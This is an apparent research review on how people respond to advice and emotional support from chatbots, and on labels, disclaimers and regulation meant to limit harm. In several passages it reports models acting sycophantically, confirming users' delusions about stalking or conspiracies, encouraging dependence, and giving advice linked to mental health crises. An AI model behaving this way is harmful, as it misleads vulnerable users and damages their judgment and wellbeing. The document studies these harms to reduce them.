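In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and collected four replies to each, two from people and two from chatbots. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, ranked the replies without knowing who wrote them. They ranked those from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human comments, by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. They also rated GPT-4o better than the newer GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, so a model with better benchmark scores doesn't necessarily give advice that people prefer.

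Nobody in this study had to follow the advice, so the raters were only predicting how well it would work. Their judgment is compatible with the British trial, because a chatbot's advice could be better than a popular Reddit comment and still leave people no happier three weeks later.

People's reactions to emotional support depend partly on whom they wanted to talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI system or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. People found the AI system more empathetic and more enjoyable than the stranger only if they had chosen it beforehand. A model rated the AI system's replies as about equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference seems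 to have come from how people took the replies. The study also compared the AI system with a stranger texting for five minutes, who is a poor substitute for a friend who knows both partners in a relationship.

### Weeks and months of use

A short conversation can change where people look for support. After the five minutes, 70.1% of the people who had talked to the AI system said they would choose an AI system over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days, and their preferences changed only when the conversations turned personal. Shi and Fang (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report that daily talks about personal issues reduced the preference for human support by 10.3% and increased the preference for AI by 11.6%. They argue that people often start using a chatbot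 for emotional support by accident, while using it for something else. For example, the woman with the invoices might mention her partner one evening after the program runs.

A stronger preference for AI wouldn't matter much if the conversations did people good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether they did. The researchers had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or UK policy debates. They also adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed feelings and showed more personal interest in the user.

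In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Yet as the month went on, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. People who had discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed policy.

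This doesn't mean the personal conversations did harm. In a separate study, 1,506 people had just one conversation, and a month later their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed personal matters every weekday. People who had discussed policy every weekday did better than both groups. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations may have taken up time people could have spent on something more helpful. But people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the rest.

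Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a possible sign of dependence. Some people would show this pattern by chance, because ratings vary for many reasons, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version, rather than policy with a more distant one, about one more would be expected to show the pattern.

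The longer-term evidence comes from people who chose to use chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. The researchers corrected for the many people who dropped out. However, unhappy people may also withdraw from their friends and turn to a chatbot for company, so the survey can't establish whether the unhappiness or the chatbot use came first.

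Trust can grow over time without any evidence that the advice is good. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 people who often used chatbots for emotional support. The participants' trust grew partly from familiarity, as the chatbot's replies became more personal, and partly from a sense that they controlled the conversation. The chatbots' positive and personal language also seemed to make participants less likely to remember that they were talking to a machine.

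### Handing over judgment

A person can feel supported by a chatbot and still lose something by letting it decide for her. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgment or take over decisions that ought to reflect her values. They used other Claude models to grade the conversations, which protected users' privacy.

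The table gives examples of the severe cases. The rates are from The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, a report on the study.

| Risk | A severe case | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Replaced moral judgment | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Decisions handed over | A user lets Claude make many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

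Moderate cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. But the bar for a moderate case was fairly low. It included regularly asking "what should I do" about important decisions, which many people also ask their friends. The grading model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, so a mild case graded as moderate would count as agreement. The 8% is a rough estimate of how many conversations deserve a closer look.

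Sharma and colleagues found far fewer signs of actual harm than of these risks. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

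Users' ratings were a poor guide to these problems. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favorably than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but not when there were signs that they had acted on false beliefs. A user with a distorted belief may therefore remain satisfied with the chatbot that encouraged it.

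### Distress, delusions and deaths

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

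The numbers in the last column are OpenAI's percentages multiplied by the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that Sharma and colleagues cite. The groups overlap, so adding the numbers together would count some people more than once.

They also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people would be psychotic or suicidal even if chatbots didn't exist, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already in trouble. OpenAI also warns that rare events are hard to count. Suppose 7 in a group of 10,000 users show real signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users. It would flag about six people correctly and ten wrongly. It could also miss people who hide how they feel.

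Individual cases provide more direct evidence of harm. The Decoder cites a New York Times report of about 50 mental health crises with alleged links to ChatGPT, including nine hospitalisations and three deaths. The Decoder also reports that the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide have sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that he deliberately got around its safety filters.

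A detailed case can show what the chatbot wrote, whether it encouraged a delusion or a plan, and whether it carried on as the person got worse. That can be enough to establish that a safeguard failed. Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations in which Claude repeatedly assured users that they were victims of stalking or conspiracies, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and rarely suggested that they see a professional. Such replies could plausibly make a delusion worse.

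But no single case can show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who is becoming manic may talk to it all night because she is ill, and its agreement may then make her worse. A chatbot is a more likely cause if she had no earlier symptoms, if the delusion grew out of its own suggestions, and if she recovered after she stopped using it. Fifty reports also cannot show how common such cases are, because nobody knows how many others went unreported.

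If the harm is rare, trials can't settle the question either. Suppose chatbots caused a crisis in 1 in 10,000 users. A trial with 2,302 people would have only about a one in five chance of including such a crisis, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had caused it. Among 800 million users, the same rate would mean 80,000 crises.

Developers have improved their safeguards since the best-known cases. *Helping people when they need it most* describes OpenAI's work to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. By October 2025, the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in especially difficult long conversations. Outside clinicians also found fewer undesirable replies from these models than from GPT-4o, although the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

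### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for a structured chatbot used by an adult with depressive symptoms who isn't in danger, particularly if her alternative is a waiting list. She can reasonably expect a modest improvement over a few weeks. She should judge the chatbot by her symptoms rather than by how much she enjoys the conversations, and see a doctor if they don't improve. The evidence is weaker for anxiety and for benefits lasting more than a couple of months.

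Occasionally using a chatbot to list options or prepare for a difficult talk seems low-risk. Nothing in the British trial suggests that following a chatbot's recommendations will make someone happier, so a person facing a decision should treat its advice as one suggestion from an adviser who has heard only her side. She can also try a small, reversible step first. She should be especially cautious when the chatbot approves of her behaviour in a quarrel, because such approval made people less willing to apologise in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

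Talking to a chatbot can also be pleasant after a bad day. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt a little better straight after talking to the relationship-seeking versions, though the effect faded over the month. They found no lasting benefit from having such conversations daily.

The results are least reassuring for people with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and Luettgau and colleagues chose a single, structured conversation partly for safety reasons. The British trials included only adults, so they can't show that chatbots are safe for teenagers. Someone who is in danger or losing touch with reality needs a doctor, a crisis line or an emergency department.

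### Signs that use is going wrong

Sharma and colleagues graded conversations on four features that tended to go along with higher risk. Users can look for the same signs in themselves.

| Feature | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the chatbot as an authority | She defers to it on particular subjects | She regularly puts its judgment above her own | She submits to it completely |
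| Attachment | She enjoys a pleasant routine | She feels it understands her better than anyone | She doesn't know who she is without it |
| Dependence | She checks it out of habit | She is distressed when it is unavailable | She can't get through the day without it |
| Vulnerability | She is under some stress but coping | She is in acute distress or her life is in upheaval | She is in a crisis or may be in danger |

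Nobody has tested whether people who watch for these signs avoid harm, and one sign alone may mean little. A recently bereaved person is vulnerable whether or not she uses a chatbot. It is more worrying if she also sees less of her friends or neglects her obligations, both of which OpenAI treats as signs of unhealthy reliance. Sending important messages exactly as the chatbot wrote them is another reason to stop and think.

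If the woman notices one of the moderate signs, she could make her next decision without the chatbot and talk it over with a friend. The severe signs warrant professional help. She may not notice that a belief is distorted, because the conversations that encourage it can feel the most helpful. Her friends and family may have to notice it instead, for example if she tells them that a chatbot has confirmed that people are following her.

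## Designing labels, sources and statements of doubt

Whoever runs a chatbot has to choose what users see besides the answer. A developer such as OpenAI makes this choice for hundreds of millions of people, and a bank or hospital with a chatbot on its website makes it for its own customers. They can add a disclaimer, a reminder that the user is talking to a machine, a phrase of doubt or a list of sources. They can also make the user think before seeing the answer, or have the chatbot ask questions first. Most of these tools can change how often people accept answers, but it is much harder to get people to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

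### What a warning can cost

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and its designer adds a warning.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 76 | 16 | 80% | 5% | 80 |
| After the warning | 60 | 12 | 60% | 25% | 68 |

The user now rejects four more wrong answers but also 16 more right ones, so over-reliance falls from 80% to 60% while correct decisions fall from 80 to 68. Her acceptance rate has dropped by 20 percentage points for both kinds of answer, which means she has become more reluctant to accept answers without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

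The warning could still be worth showing. If the answers are about sudden headaches, rejecting a right one may lead her to phone a nurse, while accepting a wrong one may leave a bleed in the brain untreated. Avoiding four such mistakes is probably worth 16 phone calls. In this example, the warning does more good than harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

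If a warning lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same number of points, it increases correct decisions only when more than half of the answers it appears on are wrong. A warning on every answer can't meet that condition if the chatbot is usually right. The designer can instead put the warning only on doubtful answers, or make it lead users to check the answer. Suppose 20 answers are wrong, and the warning appears on 14 of them and on 16 right answers. The warning is then worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is at least about 1.1 times as harmful as rejecting a right one (16 divided by 14). However, the other six wrong answers carry no warning, and users may take its absence as a sign that they are safe.

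### General disclaimers

A line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it can't help a user decide which ones to doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of those experiments, medical students who saw the standard ChatGPT warning took its diagnostic advice about as readily as those who saw none. *But it sounded confident* found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and people's willingness to seek a second medical opinion, and the disclaimer made no difference for a rash, which people considered low-risk.

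*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the best result for a general disclaimer. The experiment compared three tools and included 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and could change their answers. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem, because the chatbot might not know their full situation. A third saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth got an argument that pointed to the answer without stating it.

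The table covers LSAT questions on which the person's first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns apply the reported rates to advice that is right 50% or 80% of the time.

| Shown with the advice | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions at 50% accuracy | Correct decisions at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 56% | 55% | 62% |
| Disclaimer | 29% | 44% | 64% | 68% |
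| Highlighted words | 48% | 38% | 57% | 54% |
| Answer only implied | 42% | 37% | 61% | 59% |

All three tools reduced over-reliance on these questions, but only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues measured as the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. With advice that was right 80% of the time, the other two tools would have left people worse off than no tool at all, if they behaved in the same way. (The increases in under-reliance behind that calculation were not statistically significant.)

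This result gives only limited support for copying the disclaimer. It only just reached significance (p = 0.04) in an experiment with several comparisons, and no tool improved appropriate reliance on the bean jars. Participants had also worked out their own answers first, so they had something to compare the advice with. They saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes, as hospital staff do with repeated false alarms.

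Other general warnings have had less effect. The small icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment didn't reduce trust, and participants in the UK trial mostly followed the chatbot's advice despite a warning.

### How often chatbots show medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers stating that the model was not a doctor, or not qualified to give medical advice, fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models.

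That fall is probably real, but the starting point is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to consult a doctor, which may be the more useful message. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted both kinds of message in 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Of those answers, 85% recommended a professional, while 11% included a statement that the model was not qualified. Twenty-one of the models made that statement in fewer than 2% of their answers. Models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, and in 66% when a clinician asked about the same case.

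The share of chatbot answers that carry a disclaimer varies widely with the task and the method of counting. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, 82.8% of written answers about low back pain carried one, but only 28% of answers to questions with images did. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found them in only 1% to 2% of the answers that OpenAI's late-2024 models gave about chest X-rays. A designer should check what the researchers asked and which phrases they counted before relying on any one of these figures.

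Disclaimers and referrals should appear where users need them. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that models almost always gave explicit or urgent referrals when a question was highly urgent. But in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented eye emergencies, DeepSeek R1 was hardly more likely to include a disclaimer in the cases where its answers were more harmful. Its disclaimers were therefore almost useless to users as a sign of danger.

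*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries and rated 128 of them high-risk. Of these, 56 lacked a referral to a professional or failed to point to urgent care, and 61 contained incorrect or harmful advice. A missing referral was one of the things that made a conversation high-risk, so 56 in 128 is not the rate for health conversations in general. A disclaimer alone would not have corrected the advice in the 61 conversations.

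### Reminders that the user is talking to a machine

A reminder that the chatbot is not a person is supposed to weaken the impression that someone wise or caring wrote the reply. This can work only if the user has forgotten that fact, or if remembering it changes how she treats the advice. Some of the people Volpato and colleagues interviewed did seem to forget it during warm conversations. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who believed that a reply came from an AI were no less influenced by it.

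Another argument is that reminding users they are talking to a machine may hurt those who are lonely. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot at night because his friends are asleep and he doesn't want to burden his daughter. He knows it is a machine, and may have chosen it for that reason, since a machine won't get tired of him or tell anyone. A notice in the middle of the conversation gives him no new information and may only remind him that nobody is there. He might feel worse, or stop describing thoughts that would have led the chatbot to suggest a crisis line.

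The reminder might instead prompt him to ring his daughter the next morning. Which effect is more common probably depends on whether users have someone to ring. The experiments on labels described here used quizzes, medical questions and practical choices, so they can't show which effect is more common. A trial that could would have to give reminders to a random selection of lonely people, measure all participants' loneliness and contact with others over several weeks, and count those who got much worse.

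Until somebody runs such a trial, designers have more reason to show reminders to users who seem to believe the chatbot is conscious or has special knowledge than to show them to everyone every few hours. Suggesting someone to contact would at least give the widower something to do.

### Statements of doubt

People respond strongly to how sure a chatbot sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure", although most speakers would struggle to explain the difference between the two phrases. A designer can't assume that users will read a phrase as the probability she intended.

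In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, the best-known early test of such phrases, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

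| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

When the chatbot expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with its answers significantly less often and their own answers were significantly more accurate. The changes for impersonal doubt were not significant. Accuracy seems to have improved because people accepted fewer wrong answers. People were also more likely to report searching the internet when an answer expressed first-person doubt (34% against 23%).

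The researchers had added the expressions of doubt at random, so they were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. The phrases worked as a general warning, which is useful when an AI system is wrong half the time. If a chatbot that is right 95% of the time used the same phrases, people would mostly end up checking right answers. People who saw doubt expressed in the first person also became less willing to use the system, so a company may be tempted to leave it out.

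Statements of doubt would be much more useful if they tracked the chance of error. The models' internal probabilities could help with this, but how designers display them matters. Bo and colleagues used them to choose which words to highlight, and people then rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful without making better decisions overall. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual fragments of text led people to agree with the model more often. This may be because most of the text was unmarked and so looked as though it had been checked.

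### Source links

A source link makes an answer easier to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links and explanations with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing an AI's answer to each one. The AI was right half the time. Some of its answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, three links or both. As before, the last column applies the measured rates to a chatbot that is right 80% of the time.

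| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions in the experiment | Correct decisions at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 45% | 58% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 48% | 66% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 53% | 65% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 52% | 69% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But at these rates, showing explanations and sources together beats showing sources alone once the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. In the last column, every option does worse than accepting all the answers, which would give 80%. The experiment may exaggerate this, because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong.

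People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, against 83.3% when it was consistent. In one contradictory explanation, the chatbot said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations that work out at about half. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and those three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

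Links can't help people who don't open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, 37% of those who opened a link answered correctly, compared with 24% of those who had links but didn't open them. People who open links may be more careful anyway, and even they accepted most of the wrong answers. Links also increased people's confidence in their final answers when the AI was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. All the links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Poor links could easily do harm by making a wrong answer seem more credible.

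Designers have tried to get more people to click on sources. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that adding "I'm not sure" to answers raised the rate of checking sources from 30% to 70%. When people checked, they adopted 58% of answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was irrelevant. Combining stated doubt with sources is promising, but the pilot had only six participants. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) varied a health chatbot's warmth and formality in an experiment with 57 people. The persona influenced how often people used source pages, and its effects depended partly on their health literacy, so a manner that encourages one group to check may not suit another. More simply, Kim and colleagues propose putting the sources above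 the explanation.

### Making people think first

A chatbot can also withhold its answer until users have written down their own, or give them hints and let them finish the reasoning. Both methods make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Bo and colleagues cite earlier research that found these methods effective, but participants in their own experiment rated advice as less helpful when it only implied the answer.

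A design that helps people resist bad advice can also make them less likely to use good advice. In the bean-jar task, Bo and colleagues gave one group the steps of an estimate without the final calculation. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, the share of people who resisted bad advice rose from 15% to 43%, but the share who used good advice fell from 91% to 67%. Some people apparently decided that the sum wasn't worth doing. The group also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on the question.

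Participants in every group of this experiment had to give their own view first, so the results can't show how much doing so helped. It could also backfire if a sycophantic chatbot receives the user's view and agrees with it. A designer could avoid this by keeping the user's first answer on the screen without sending it to the chatbot.

### Clarifying questions

Clarifying questions can improve an answer, as Breda and colleagues found with symptoms, but they may also make people less careful with it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock that a fitter could install within a week. The chatbot asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it recommended a plan. Each person saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by setting a two-week wait for the lock.

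| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the chatbot's questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and accepted more plans, both sound and flawed. (Rejecting a sound plan wasn't necessarily a mistake, because people could ask for changes to suit their tastes.) Those who had answered questions accepted 60% of the flawed plans when the flaw concerned something the chatbot had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. Yet 143 of the 180 participants reported that they always or often check details or compare options when they use AI.

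The questions are still worth keeping, because they let the chatbot fit a plan to the user's tastes. Zheng and colleagues matched the plans to people's answers, and chose between the options at random when the chatbot had asked nothing, so part of the rise in acceptance may have come from plans that suited people better. A designer could try listing each of the user's requirements beside the part of the plan meant to meet it. The user would then see the one-week deadline next to the two-week wait. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this layout, although their participants could already see the requirements elsewhere on the screen.

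### When nothing can be checked

All of these experiments needed questions with right and wrong answers. Several of the tools are much less useful when a user asks whether to leave her partner.

Source links can support the facts in the advice, but no page can confirm that she should leave. A list of respectable links at the end could make the recommendation look as well supported as those facts, so a designer should attach each link to the claim it supports.

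Developers can test a chatbot's stated confidence only where they can check its answers. If it says it is "70% sure" about points of tax law, they can collect 1,000 such answers and count whether about 700 are right. They cannot do this for advice to leave a partner, because there is no ground truth. They could ask users a year later whether they were glad they followed the advice, but the percentage would then reflect satisfaction, and people often come to approve of whatever they chose. The chatbot should give percentages only for predictions and facts, and explain in words why its other answers are uncertain.

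A general instruction to "verify this information" also makes little sense here, because the user has nothing to verify it against. Prompts to think first remain more useful, because she can write down what matters to her before she reads the advice and then see whether the advice took it into account. Clarifying questions can still bring out facts she left out, though they may also make her feel that the chatbot understands the relationship when it has only her account of it. She can also notice contradictions without an outside source, such as when a reply first calls her partner considerate and later treats him as selfish.

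### A label for the particular question

A more useful label might tell the user what kind of question she has asked, what the chatbot has not heard, and who could check the answer. For the question about her partner, it could read:

> This is partly a decision about what you value, so no source can settle it. I have heard only your side, and I don't know how your partner would describe the last two years. A friend who knows you both could tell you what is missing. A housing adviser could check what I wrote about the tenancy.

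The label for a question about a changing mole would be much shorter. The user would read that the question has a medical answer and that a doctor can examine the mole but the chatbot can't.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives some support to this approach. It awards two points out of five to an answer that merely tells the patient to consult a doctor, and three to one that names the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray. To get five, an answer must also separate what is established from what is only possible and, where relevant, propose a sensible next step or explain why the doubt can't be resolved yet. But high marks on this rubric don't prove that patients would make better decisions.

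No experiment described here tested the whole label, and the evidence for its parts is indirect.

| Part of the label | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of question this is | Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail improved checking and appropriate reliance | They found no study that compared different kinds of content |
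| What the chatbot has not heard | The disclaimer used by Bo and colleagues mentioned that the chatbot might lack context | It was the same every time, and the logic questions were already complete |
| Who could check | *But it sounded confident* looked at disclaimers and willingness to seek a second opinion | It measured what people intended to do, and the effect was inconsistent |

The label could fail in several ways. The chatbot might sort questions incorrectly, and labelling a sign of a stroke as a matter of personal judgment would be worse than giving no label. A careful account of what is missing might make the advice seem more thoughtful and so make people more likely to accept it, as clarifying questions did. If the same three sentences appeared under every reply, people would probably stop reading them.

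A designer could test a label by randomly assigning users to see the label, a general disclaimer or nothing. For questions with known answers, she should measure how often users rely on the chatbot too much and how often they rely on it too little. For questions without known answers, she could record whether users added a missing fact, contacted the person suggested on the label, or took a smaller step before committing themselves. The test should run for at least several weeks, because users may stop noticing a label that worked on the first day.

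## Deciding whether to restrict a use

Unlike a label, which leaves the user free to act on an answer or ignore it, a restriction takes away part of that choice. A company or legislature stops the chatbot from giving some kind of help or limits who may receive it. This can protect people from advice they can't judge, but it can also leave them with no advice.

### Six options

Suppose a legislature is worried about people who ask a chatbot whether to stop taking antidepressants. It has at least six options, listed roughly from mild to strict. A company could adopt most of them on its own.

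| Option | What the user would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required label | The full answer and a notice that a machine wrote it | She may ignore the notice |
| Referral to a person | The full answer and the number of a clinic or crisis line | She may be unable to reach or afford anyone |
| Information without a recommendation | An account of withdrawal symptoms, but no view on whether to stop | The choice of facts can amount to a recommendation |
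| Age limit | The full answer, if she is an adult | The company has to check everyone's age |
| Approval after a trial | An answer only from a chatbot that has passed | Trials are slow and miss rare harms |
| Ban | A refusal | She may turn to something worse |

The order is only rough, since an age limit is a ban for a 15-year-old and no restriction at all for her mother.

As a compromise, a company could let the chatbot give information without a recommendation, but the line between the two is hard to draw. If the chatbot lists six withdrawal symptoms and no reasons why people stop, the user will probably take this as advice to continue. If she asks what most people in her position do, the company has to decide whether a reply would count as a recommendation. The option works better for the question about leaving a partner. A chatbot could help the woman list what she would gain and lose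 without giving a verdict. She would lose little of proven value by not getting one, since the British trial found no lasting benefit from a chatbot's advice.

A trial before approval would seldom be large enough to rule out rare harm. To be 95% confident that a chatbot causes a crisis in fewer than 1 in 10,000 users, a regulator would need a trial of about 30,000 people, even if none of them had a crisis. Some participants would have crises for other reasons, so in practice the trial would have to be larger. The Therabot trial had 210 participants. A regulator could instead ask for a trial that shows a benefit and then monitor users after release, as regulators do with medicines. It would also have to decide how much a developer may change the model before the approval lapses.

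### The case for restriction

Governments already restrict who may give certain kinds of advice, mainly where clients can't tell good advice from bad. Patients can't judge a diagnosis for themselves, so the state tests doctors before letting them practice. The Illinois legislator Barbara Hernandez made a similar argument about therapy in *Rep Barbara Hernandez backs AI healthcare reform bill* (Illinois House Democrats, 2025). She compared chatbots that imitate doctors with people who pretend to have medical training, and argued that those responsible should face serious consequences. Shekar and colleagues found that lay people judged 87% of poor AI medical answers valid, which fits her argument.

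A regulator could respond by paying professionals to mark a sample of answers and publishing each chatbot's error rate. Users would know more and lose nothing. But few people would look up the rate when they were frightened, and there would be no rate to publish for the question about the partner. The argument is therefore much stronger for medicine and law, where experts can identify errors that users miss, than for life decisions, where nobody can identify them.

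Competition won't reliably drive out bad advisers, because users who don't recognise bad advice will reward advice they like, as most people did in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. But a legislature can change advisers' incentives without banning the advice. For example, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) bar companies from using what people type into a mental health chatbot to choose which products to advertise to them.

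Harm also tends to fall on people who are least able to protect themselves. Joy Alafia, who directs the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, warned in a press release from Senator Padilla's office that the technology can miss emotional cues, make psychotic episodes worse or validate a client instead of guiding her. If a chatbot cheers up a thousand people slightly and encourages one suicide, its average effect may look fine, but few people would find that acceptable. A company can't always tell who is vulnerable, so a rule that protects vulnerable people must either apply to everyone or depend on a detector that will miss some people and wrongly flag others. Someone in distress at three in the morning may also have the most to lose from a refusal.

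In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the state's association of social workers (NASW-NV) objects that AI platforms were offering "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. It is right that a harmed client can complain to a therapist's licensing board, which can stop the therapist from practising. But the association also says it is protecting the integrity of licensed professionals, and its members compete with chatbots for clients. This financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that people would get licensed care if the chatbot were restricted.

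States don't require a licence for all emotional support. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* exempts religious counselling and peer support from its rules on therapy. A defender of the Act could argue that chatbots are different, because a priest or a former patient knows the people they support and sees only a few dozen of them, whereas a chatbot may be talking to millions.

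### The case against restriction

The most immediate objection to a restriction is that many people have no professional to turn to. Anthropic found users telling Claude they had come to it because they couldn't reach or afford one. Sumaya Laher, a psychologist quoted in Wits University's *Trust*, also points to the anonymity of a chatbot, which matters where mental illness carries a stigma. People who avoid clinics out of shame may still avoid them if a chatbot turns them away.

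Supporters of restriction can reply that a shortage of therapists is a reason to train and pay more of them. Governments may feel less pressure to do this if they accept chatbots as the service for people who can't afford anything else. This is a serious long-term concern, but training more therapists won't help someone who needs to talk to somebody now.

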